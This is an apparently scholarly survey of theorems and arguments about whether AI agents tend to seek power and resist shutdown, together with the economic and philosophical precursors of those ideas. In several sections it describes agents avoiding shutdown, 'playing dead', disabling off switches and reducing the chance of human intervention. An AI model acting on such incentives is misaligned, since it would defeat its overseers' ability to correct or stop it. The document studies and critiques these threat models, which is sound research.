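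Whether having more options favours survival also depends on whether the system's goals are about moves or later outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless it immediately climbs down the ladder. There are four other moves, so a system that is retargetable over its next move will usually choose one of those and die, whereas a system that is retargetable over later outcomes will usually climb down, because more outcomes are reachable if it survives. Turner and Tadepalli think that retargetability over moves alone is less worrying, but also less useful to the people building the system.

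### Goals that fit the training

The objection remains that nobody chooses a machine's goals by shuffling rewards. Training favours some goals and rules out others, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training does not rule out.

They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which all the agent's actions in training were optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit this training. If the designers then move the coin elsewhere, an agent with the second goal will run past it.

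The agent then faces a new situation where one action certainly shuts it down and the others let it continue. During training, it never visited any of the states it can reach from here, so Krakovna and Kramar can shuffle the rewards of those states without changing the rewards the agent received in training. They assume the agent collects the shutdown reward once but can return to some other states repeatedly.

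With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, a state that the agent reaches on the next step and never leaves counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits. If shutdown has a reward of 8 and this state has a reward of 0.5, shutting down is worth 8 and continuing is worth 5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 80. In general, when shutdown is the best choice, it must have a higher reward than any state that counts as more than one visit. The swap moves that higher reward to a state where the agent can collect it repeatedly.

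If n states each count as more than one visit, the n-to-1 theorem applies. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown (10/11 when n is 10). An impatient agent has fewer such states. With a discount rate of 0.5, a state that takes two steps to reach counts as exactly one visit even if the agent stays there forever, so it doesn't qualify.

To get from a share of goals to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, and it is a strong one. If training tended to produce goals that assign zero reward to everything the agent has never encountered, shutting down and continuing would be equally good, and the theorem would make no prediction. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and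 that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The proof also needs an unlisted assumption, that shuffling the rewards in the new states leaves a goal that still fits the training. This may fail if the agent could have reached those states during training but chose not to, because the shuffled rewards might make that choice a mistake. The argument is safest when the agent had no way to reach the new situation from its training, as when engineers move it to an entirely new environment.

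In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying in operation could help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so predicting whether the agent will resist shutdown requires knowing how much weight each goal has. He adds that an argument about catastrophe has to show that agents resist shutdown in the situations where continuing would be catastrophic. Showing that they resist it in most situations doesn't establish this, because many goals would do badly in a catastrophe.

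### Partial observation, several agents and small changes

Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply their theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. Later work on partial observation uses a different kind of model, which doesn't count goals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot wants whatever a particular person wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person is rational, the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch, because the person will stop it only when the action would be bad.

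*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a machine that is trying to help a person who has different information. The machine may have a reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational, since someone who lacks some of the facts can reasonably stop an action that would have helped. A machine may therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a bad goal.

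Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether a system that accepts shutdown will still do so after a small change in its environment. Suppose every nearly optimal policy shuts down within N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that are close enough to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps, unless they "play dead" by entering a state that is almost identical to shutdown but that they can later leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. They also bound how quickly a fixed system, such as a language model, can become less likely to shut down as its inputs move away from those used in testing. That result doesn't require the system to have a reward function.

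*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines when these results would help predict what a particular agent will do. It argues that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer, and in those cases knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict its choice. Prediction is easier when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) notes that the majority theorems describe most goals rather than any one agent, and offers an argument about a single agent instead. Suppose an agent's goal is worth 100 to it if nobody intervenes and 40 if somebody does. With a 10% chance of intervention, the expected value is 94, and halving that chance raises it to 97. The agent therefore has some reason to make intervention less likely, whatever the goal is. But Clark assumes that the agent considers its goal settled,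 sees no benefit in being corrected, and doesn't need the people who can intervene to do well. The calculation also leaves out what the agent would lose by interfering.

There are fewer results about settings with several agents. Clark cites POWERplay, a software toolkit that Harris of Gladstone AI released in 2022. It measures incentives to seek power in small simulated worlds, some with more than one agent, but these measurements don't extend the theorems to multiple agents.

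### A theorem prover

An automated theorem prover receives a mathematical statement and searches for a proof that a checker will accept. Its goal parameter is the statement, and its outcomes are the texts it can print. A good prover is retargetable over proofs, since a different statement leads to a different proof.

It is much harder to find anything else that the statement can change. Suppose the operators switch the machine off after an hour whatever happens. The statement then has no effect on whether the prover is running after 61 minutes, so in this respect the prover, like the woman who always turns left, does the same thing whatever its goal. Without a time limit, it would run longer on harder statements, so its running time would depend on its goal parameter. But a long search isn't an attempt to avoid being switched off, and the prover would stop just as easily if someone unplugged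 it.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would apply only if the prover could choose between shutting down and continuing, and had learned a goal that assigned values to both. A system trained only on mathematics has no data about shutdown. If engineers gave it the choice, its network would still produce some output, but that output could be an accident of its training rather than a sign of a preference.

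Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process rather than to the finished system. The training process has its own goal parameter, the reward. Engineers usually reward a prover for proofs that the checker accepts. If they rewarded it for short proofs or for using a lot of memory, the same training algorithm would probably produce a different prover. Training is therefore retargetable over how the prover searches as well as what it proves.

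A prover can't learn from rewards to copy itself to another computer if nothing it prints can cause that, just as DQN couldn't learn to collect treasure it never reached. This limit comes from what the prover is connected to, so it would no longer hold if engineers trained the same algorithm with access to a command line.

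## Do the theorems tell us what a real system would do?

Giving a prover a command line would widen what it could do, but the theorems would still be about most goals, not about the goals this prover had. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as money or survival, would raise the chances of achieving many different goals.
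- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence says that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that a warning about catastrophe needs a further claim, that agents would pursue these goals to a catastrophic degree. He has plenty of uses for money and hopes to be paid monthly, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing.

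Gallow makes a related point in *Instrumental Divergence* about the downsides of acquiring resources. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Gallow argues that anyone who replies that the downsides would be small for a superintelligent machine is already assuming something about the machine's desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want.

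### Useful compared with what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap even earlier in Bostrom's argument. He reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and the second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. They imply that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire those resources. Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second.

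If an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, we need a baseline for comparison, and two possible baselines give the wrong answer in some cases. The first is the probability of the goal if the agent does nothing. By this standard, doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet a job applicant may be certain to get the job by keeping quiet and certain to lose it by pestering the department. The second is the probability just before the agent acts. Suppose an academic will probably publish regularly and has a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing only now and then would give a 75% chance, so it would count as working against tenure, even though publishing nothing would give a chance of 0.1%.

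Sharadin's solution is that promotion always compares two actions. Occasional publishing promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The premise about resources is therefore incomplete until it specifies the alternative. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up a fortune first might serve this goal better than sitting still, but it would be worse than going straight to the shop. Sharadin also suspects that any reasons of this kind would be very weak.

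This is a good objection to the argument in words, but a weaker one to the theorems, which always compare one option with another. For example, the result about the woman at the street corner compares turning right with turning left.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes for the sake of argument that she has desires and that we should treat them as random. He represents her desires as a function that assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy her. His probability distribution over these functions meets three conditions: every outcome has the same expected number, each outcome's number is distributed symmetrically around that average, and the numbers for different outcomes are independent.

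Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer action A to action B as to prefer B to A. This limits convergence, because no action can have more than an even chance of being her favourite. She would have to prefer it to every alternative, and there is only an even chance that she prefers it to any one of them. Gallow also proves that when each of n actions has its own possible outcomes, Sia chooses each action with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three actions.

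Within these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, if the random numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. An action whose result is certain is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Suppose one action has a single certain result and two others each have four equally likely results. Sia would choose the first about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or technology should generally leave less to chance. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, since Sia can't know what she would choose afterwards.

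Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose the first prize. Three outcomes are possible, and two of them follow from keeping her desires. If the values she assigns to all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. But Gallow's calculation is about the moment before the change, when Sia still judges both options by her present desires.

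The strongest bias is towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose a different prize is on offer on each of ten days, and the game ends as soon as Sia takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best of the ten, so she waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. The calculation is the same for a fork with a dead end on one side and nine places on the other.

But Gallow argues that wanting more choices differs from wanting to survive. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so random desires tend to favour playing. It is also unclear whether a future without people would contain more choices, because other people force many decisions on an agent. Gallow concludes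 that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but is "mostly false". He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources.

Gallow's result depends on letting Sia care about how she reaches an outcome. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the cinema is worth the same to the woman whichever street she takes to get there. Gallow thinks real decisions are different. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi, she might not want to stop calculating to take over the planet, even if she could calculate faster afterwards.

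One critic of the argument compared two plans. Sia could make a million small changes to the world, or she could improve her technology first and then make 999,999 larger changes. If her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of these exact plans. But if better technology makes many more results possible, many more plans start with improving it, and so will most versions of Sia. Gallow replied that Sia is also somewhat biased against such plans because they leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias was stronger. He challenged anyone who disliked his probabilities to propose better ones. The challenge is fair, because any claim about what Sia will "probably" do requires some view of which desires are likely.

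### Which options give more power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney also gives his agent random goals but reaches a more favourable conclusion. The agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting list of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

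He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a set of goals more or less likely, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of situations, based on how an agent chooses between two of them. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Each condition has to hold for every distribution of goals that fits the assumptions.

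If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the preference for it is strictly convergent. Survival roughly fits, since a dead agent has only one lottery left and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Convergence is absolute if the better situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always move a little more probability to an outcome it prefers. The agent would then accept even a small risk of something bad to reach the better situation.

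Such clear cases are rare, because most choices involve giving something up. Tarsney therefore also compares situations after renaming their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, but he proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of situations. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In situation B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

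| Agent's goal | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, because it mainly needs to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses B. Tarsney's assumptions allow both kinds of goal, so whether a random agent is more likely to choose A or B depends on how common each kind is. Ranking A and B by how much power they give would not predict the choice.

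The problem mostly disappears when an agent could get the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would do better with that much power, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to get the power. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power rules out a quiet private life, Tarsney expects convergence to be much less predictive. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza that any one of them suggested, each friend has absolute power over the order.

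Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they count outcomes differently. If an outcome includes the action that led to it, as in Gallow's examples, different actions never lead to the same outcome, so neither action can offer all the other's lotteries and more. That leaves only the comparison after renaming, which in general is weakly convergent. Tarsney does consider agents that care about their own actions. Such an agent might hate seeking power so much that it never does, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so a tendency towards power could remain.

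### Shuffled goals and actual goals

Thorstad directs his more technical objections at Turner and colleagues' use of orbits, in which every shuffled version of a reward function counts equally. He first argues that, in the usual argument for catastrophe, the shutdown result is used to answer the suggestion that people could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over. It doesn't show that the machine would try. The result about POWER doesn't show this either, because an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more ways of achieving its goals. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would take resources from others.

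Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems are about resources, and they show an agent stripping a region when it is indifferent, or nearly so, to what happens there. A defender can cite them, but the dispute is about whether a real machine would be that indifferent to people.

Thorstad also argues that the counting depends on how someone draws the map. The café on the woman's map could be replaced with a lounge that she can never leave, with 100 armchairs she can move between freely. If each armchair has its own reward and only her long-run average reward matters, the best place to end up is on the left in 100 of 102 cases. Thorstad similarly replaces the machine's single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the machine does things like count sheep. The theorem then implies that most goals make it optimal to enter Dreamland and stay.

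Anyone who accepts that conclusion must admit that the danger is easy to fix, because engineers could offer machines a Dreamland. The alternative is to reply that a sophisticated machine would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but thinks it gives up the original argument, because the number of states on each side no longer shows what an agent would prefer.

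The best response probably comes from Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem, which shuffles only the settings that steer a system. If no likely training process would make a machine care which sheep it counted, swapping the rewards of two sheep doesn't produce a goal the machine could have had. Dreamland would then count as one option or a few. This saves the theorem, but applying it requires finding out which outcomes a machine can be trained to value separately. Krakovna and Kramar's estimate that at least 10/11 of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown has the same weakness, since it assumes the machine could value ten states independently.

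Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list raises the share of shuffles in which a crime gets the highest value from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

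The analogy works because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values, but we know less about how a new kind of machine would. The argument for catastrophe assumes that before deployment, developers will find it hard to be very confident that training has removed a dangerous tendency. Tarsney states this premise without defending it, and thinks it is still unclear whether removing such tendencies will be hard. But he adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

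Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He doubts that such errors would grow into a readiness to disempower humanity, and points out that language models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model with a task and the means to carry it out may not act in line with its answers. Thorstad is right that the theorem can't supply a probability that a particular machine will be dangerous, but his optimism rests on claims about training that also need evidence.

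### Are the plans themselves dangerous?

Some writers on AI risk think it is a mistake to focus so much on an agent's goals. Zack Davis has called instrumental convergence a fact about the set of possible plans and not about "AI psychology". Rob Bensinger gave a more detailed version of this argument in 2023. He considers a plan picked at random from every plan that could be written down, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond human ability, such as a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. In his view, the danger comes from the task, whether or not the plan's writer was hostile.

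Alex Turner, the lead author of the POWER theorems, replies that Bensinger's claim is different from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. Bensinger is claiming that most *plans* that achieve a certain hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

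Turner argues that both claims also depend on how a system selects its plans, which is all he means by "psychology". Even choosing at random among successful plans, with a preference for short ones, is a way of selecting them. A system that hated lying would choose differently from one that hated people, even if both had the same plans available.

Turner concedes that the world limits which plans a system can choose. Suppose the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80% chance. He calls this difference of ten percentage points the alignment tax. The world determines its size, but whether the system accepts the lower chance of success depends on the system. If a task has no safe solution, the danger lies in attempting it, but if safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from how the system chooses. Turner also allows that it is reasonable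 to conjecture that training a system very hard for success would make it choose dangerous plans by default.

One reply to Turner uses an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. The count of arrangements is a good explanation of why an ordinary person will fail, even though a device that tracked the particles and opened and shut the door at the right moments could in principle succeed. Perhaps a count of plans similarly explains why an ordinary attempt to build a powerful machine would go badly. The critic thought this question was open and objected only that Turner hadn't settled it.

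Counting works for gas because the particles mix thoroughly and nothing sorts them. With 100 particles, more than 55% are on one side about a quarter of the time. With 10,000, this happens less than once in a billion billion tries. A planner, however, sorts plans, so it is more like the device at the door than the person who closes it. That doesn't make it safe, since it might select for success and ignore everything else. But we can't predict whether a system would choose a dangerous plan from the number of such plans alone. We also need evidence about how training makes the system choose.

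### A system that has proved the theorem

None of these positions gives the proof itself any role in making an agent seek power. The woman at the corner turns right because of her rewards and her map, whether or not she knows what an orbit is. Sia's biases would be the same if she had never studied decision theory. So proving the theorem makes a difference to a system only if the result changes what it does next.

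On Thorstad's view, a system that proved such a theorem would have established something about goals in general. Predicting that the system itself will seek power would require evidence about its own values and how strongly it holds them, which the proof doesn't provide. Sharadin would also want to know what alternatives the system had. Getting more memory might help a prover finish a search when the alternative is continuing with too little, but this doesn't show that seizing every computer on Earth would be better than its other options.

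Gallow sets aside the question of whether an intelligent system needs desires, and mentions a machine that calculates digits of pi without wanting to. His probabilities don't apply to a theorem prover that has no desires. How a prover with desires would behave depends on the choices it actually faces. If it could either print its answer and stop or go on searching, its choice would be like the one between taking a prize and waiting, and random desires might favour going on.

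Tarsney's analysis depends on what the prover can bring about. If its output can affect only whether a checker accepts a proof, its range of lotteries is very small and it cannot gain near-absolute power, even if the theorem it proves is about power.

On Bensinger's view, the risk depends on the task. A random proof that a checker accepts is very different from a random plan for simulating a brain, and most proofs do nothing when someone reads them. The risk would rise if people asked the same system to plan a brain simulation, even if it had never proved anything about agents. Turner would ask whether the theorem had become part of how the system selects its outputs. If the system only stores the theorem with its other results, it will choose as it did before.

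## How often has the same idea been discovered independently?

Economists and philosophers proved that keeping options open can be valuable long before anyone connected the idea with AI. If many people came to the same idea separately, it is probably easy to reach. The strength of this evidence depends on what each of them proved and how independently they worked.

### The forest and the ring road

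A planner who compares a project's benefits with its costs often doesn't know what some of the benefits will be. Planners traditionally replaced each uncertain benefit with its average. Two papers from 1974 showed that this can lead to the wrong choice when a decision is irreversible.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris running through public forests. The city can still build the road later if it waits, but once it builds, the forest is lost for good. Henry proved that planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about activities with uncertain environmental costs. In certain important cases, the uncertainty itself reduces an activity's net benefit,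 so an efficient policy would restrict the activity somewhat.

For example, suppose the owner of a site can irreversibly develop it and earn 10 in each of two periods. If she preserves it, she gets 5 now. In the second period she learns whether the preserved site is worth 30 or 0, with equal probability, and can still develop it and earn 10 instead.

Developing now gives her 20 in total. If she preserves the site but ignores that she will learn more, she compares an average of 15 from continued preservation with 10 from development, so she plans to keep preserving and expects 5 + 15 = 20. If she accounts for the learning, she knows that she will preserve the site if it is worth 30 and develop it if it is worth 0. The second period is then worth 20 on average and the total is 25, so the option is worth 5.

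The result depends on the development being irreversible. If she could undo it at no cost, she would develop now, earn 10, and still have the choice worth 20 later.

Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept, option value, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it exists even for people who care only about average outcomes.

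### Two short proofs

The first of the two facts behind this example is that the best of a larger set is never worse than the best of a smaller set inside it. If every option in A is also in B, then

max of u over B ≥ max of u over A

where u is the value of an option. The proof is that the best option in A is also available in B.

The second fact is that the average of the best is at least the best of the averages. Let u(a, s) be the value of option a in case s, and let E be the average over the possible cases. Then

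E[maxₐ u(a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The proof starts with any option b. In every case, the best option is worth at least as much as b, so the average of the best values is at least b's average value. This is true for every b, including the option with the highest average. The two sides are equal only if a single option is best, or ties for best, in every case that has some chance of occurring.

In the second period, the owner's best choice is worth 30 in one case and 10 in the other, an average of 20. Of her two choices, the better one averages 15 and the other averages 10. The option is worth the difference between 20 and 15, which is 5.

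The cases can be states of the world, tastes or goals. If they are goals, the left-hand side is essentially the average that Turner and colleagues build POWER from. Their results about most goals also need the swap argument.

### Waiting to build a factory

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, with no obligation to do so. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the opportunity to invest as such an option. The firm in their model wants to maximise the present value of its profits.

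In Fisher's retelling of their basic model, the firm can pay for a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall after the first year and then stay the same. Suppose the factory costs 1,600, the interest rate is 10%, and a widget sells for 200 this year and then for either 300 or 100, with equal chance. If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and an average of 200 in every later year. These sales are worth 2,200 today, which is 600 more than the factory costs, so under the usual rule the firm should build.

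But if the firm waits, it will build only if the price rises, and will then make 3,300 − 1,600 = 1,700. Since the price has a one in two chance of rising and the profit would come a year later, waiting is worth 773 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable, because waiting is worth 173 more.

Fisher argued that this option value and quasi-option value are equivalent, and repeated the claim in a 2000 journal article. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) found flaws in his proof. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) then worked out the general relationship between the two values.

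Quasi-option value compares preserving with and without the prospect of learning. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares the best the owner can do if she is free to decide later with the best she can do if she has to develop now or never. Both are 5 for the site above, but this changes if preserving the site yields less in the first period:

| Yield from preserving now | Develop now | Preserve without learning | Preserve with learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
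|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| −2 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the owner has to pay 2 for upkeep if she preserves the site. Learning would still be worth 5 to her once she had preserved it, but the upkeep makes preserving it too expensive, so she should develop immediately.

The early results were also about all-or-nothing projects. If the owner can develop any fraction of the site and the benefits aren't proportional to the fraction, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour developing less at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect is more widespread than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

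### Free information

Philosophers came to the second lemma through a puzzle about evidence. In 1957, A. J. Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor could base the probability that Eclipse will win only on the fact that a champion jockey will ride him, or on that fact and many others. Ayer was criticising the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory both probabilities are correct, so he asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

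In a three-page note in 1967, I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before choosing, and does better if the result might change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that the proof depends on the second lemma. An agent who observes first can choose the best act for each possible result, whereas an agent who doesn't has to choose one act for all of them.

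Torsell illustrates a similar argument with coins of different colours. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. If 40% of the coins in a bag are red and the rest are blue, a coin drawn at random lands heads half the time, so a bettor who can't see its colour will call the flip correctly 50% of the time. A bettor who can see the colour will call heads for red and tails for blue, and will be right 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 74% of the time.

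Good was far from the first to prove this. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof that later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He treated an agent's expected gain as a function of the probability it assigns to some proposition, and showed that the graph of this function never bends downwards. New evidence moves the agent to one of several points on the curve, and on average those points are at least as high as the one where it started. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published her own argument in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage published a proof in 1954. Nils-Eric Sahlin, who introduced Ramsey's note, mentions an earlier discussion by Charles Sanders Peirce in 1876.

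Good's theorem assumes that observing costs nothing and doesn't change the outcomes of the available acts. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim about informed decisions. For example, a reader who looks up the ending of a detective novel before deciding whether to buy it makes a better-informed decision, but the book is now less enjoyable.

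### Preferring a longer menu

The results described so far start with uncertainty and derive a reason to keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started with the preference for keeping options open. He considered a person who chooses a set of options now and will pick one option from it later. This person finds a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer the union of two sets to either set alone.

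Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant a week ahead. One restaurant serves only steak, another only fish, and a third serves both. The diner may prefer the third because they don't know what they will want. For example, steak might be worth 6 in one mood and 2 in another, and fish 2 in the first mood and 6 in the second. If the moods are equally likely, either dish alone is worth 4 on average, but a menu with both is worth 6.

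Kreps proved that this kind of explanation is always available for a finite set of options, given one more condition. If adding some dishes to a menu makes it no better, adding the same dishes to a longer version of that menu must make it no better either. The person then ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best dish for each taste, though they may never think about tastes. An agent with a consistent preference for larger menus therefore behaves like one that is unsure of its later goals, even if it has only one goal and just likes having choices.

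### Counting moves and futures

Chess programmers had a practical reason to value options, because a machine can't search every possible game. In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon suggested a formula for scoring positions. It mostly counts pieces, but it also counts mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, with each additional move worth a tenth of a pawn. At about the same time, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater counted the legal moves available in a sample of master games and found that the eventual winners had more of them on average.

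Neither result is a theorem about chess. Mobility is a rough substitute for the chance of winning, and it can mislead. For example, a player whose only legal move is checkmate is better off than a player who has forty legal moves but no checkmate among them.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a more general measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

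empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of a fixed number of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequence at random. Random changes in the surroundings don't count, because the agent's actions don't affect them.

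If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. On the woman's map, her empowerment over one step is 0 bits at the café and 1 bit at both the corner and the square. Over two steps, it rises to about 1.6 bits at the corner, because she can reach the café, the cinema or the library.

Klyubin and his colleagues suggested designing agents to keep their empowerment high when they have no particular task, but didn't prove that most goals favour doing so. Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives more intuitive results than empowerment in some cases. The two measures also grow differently with the number of end states. Going from 1 end state to 2 adds one bit of empowerment, and so does going from 10 to 20. With independent uniform rewards, POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in the first case and from 10/11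 to 20/21 in the second.

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer presented a similar idea as physics. They defined a "causal entropic force" that pushes a system towards states from which a greater variety of futures is possible:

F = T × ∇S(τ)

S(τ) is the entropy, or spread, of the paths that the system could follow over a period τ. ∇ gives the direction in which S(τ) rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, a particle moved to the middle of a box, a cart swung a pole upright and balanced it, and one disc used another to free a third from a tube. They suggested that intelligence and this kind of entropy might be deeply connected.

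Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied in the *New Yorker* that inanimate objects don't behave like this and that the simulations were toy problems. They added that an ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting to keep both options. The physicist Bert Kappen raised a mathematical objection. If time passes in separate steps and the random noise is the same in every state, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system starts, so S(τ) is the same everywhere and the force is zero. Even without this objection, the simulations would show only what happens when a programmer adds such a force, and wouldn't explain why an agent with other goals would act as if the force were there.

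### Growing first

Turnpike theory, a branch of economics that Lionel McKenzie surveyed in 1976, is about how a planner can accumulate resources to maximise an economy's final stock of goods, or the benefits it produces over time. Under suitable conditions, the best plan for a long period keeps the economy close to one particular path for most of that period, almost regardless of where the economy starts and what mix of goods the planner wants at the end. The name comes from the American word for a toll motorway. Drivers on long journeys often use the same motorway even if they are going to different towns.

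For example, suppose one planner wants wheat and another wants wool. Either good grows by 5% a year. Either planner can convert their stock into machines, which grow by 10% a year, but converting it and back loses a fifth of its value. After four years, one unit becomes 1.17 units with machines and 1.22 without them. After five, it becomes 1.29 with machines and 1.28 without. Both planners should therefore build machines if they have at least five years, even though they want different goods.

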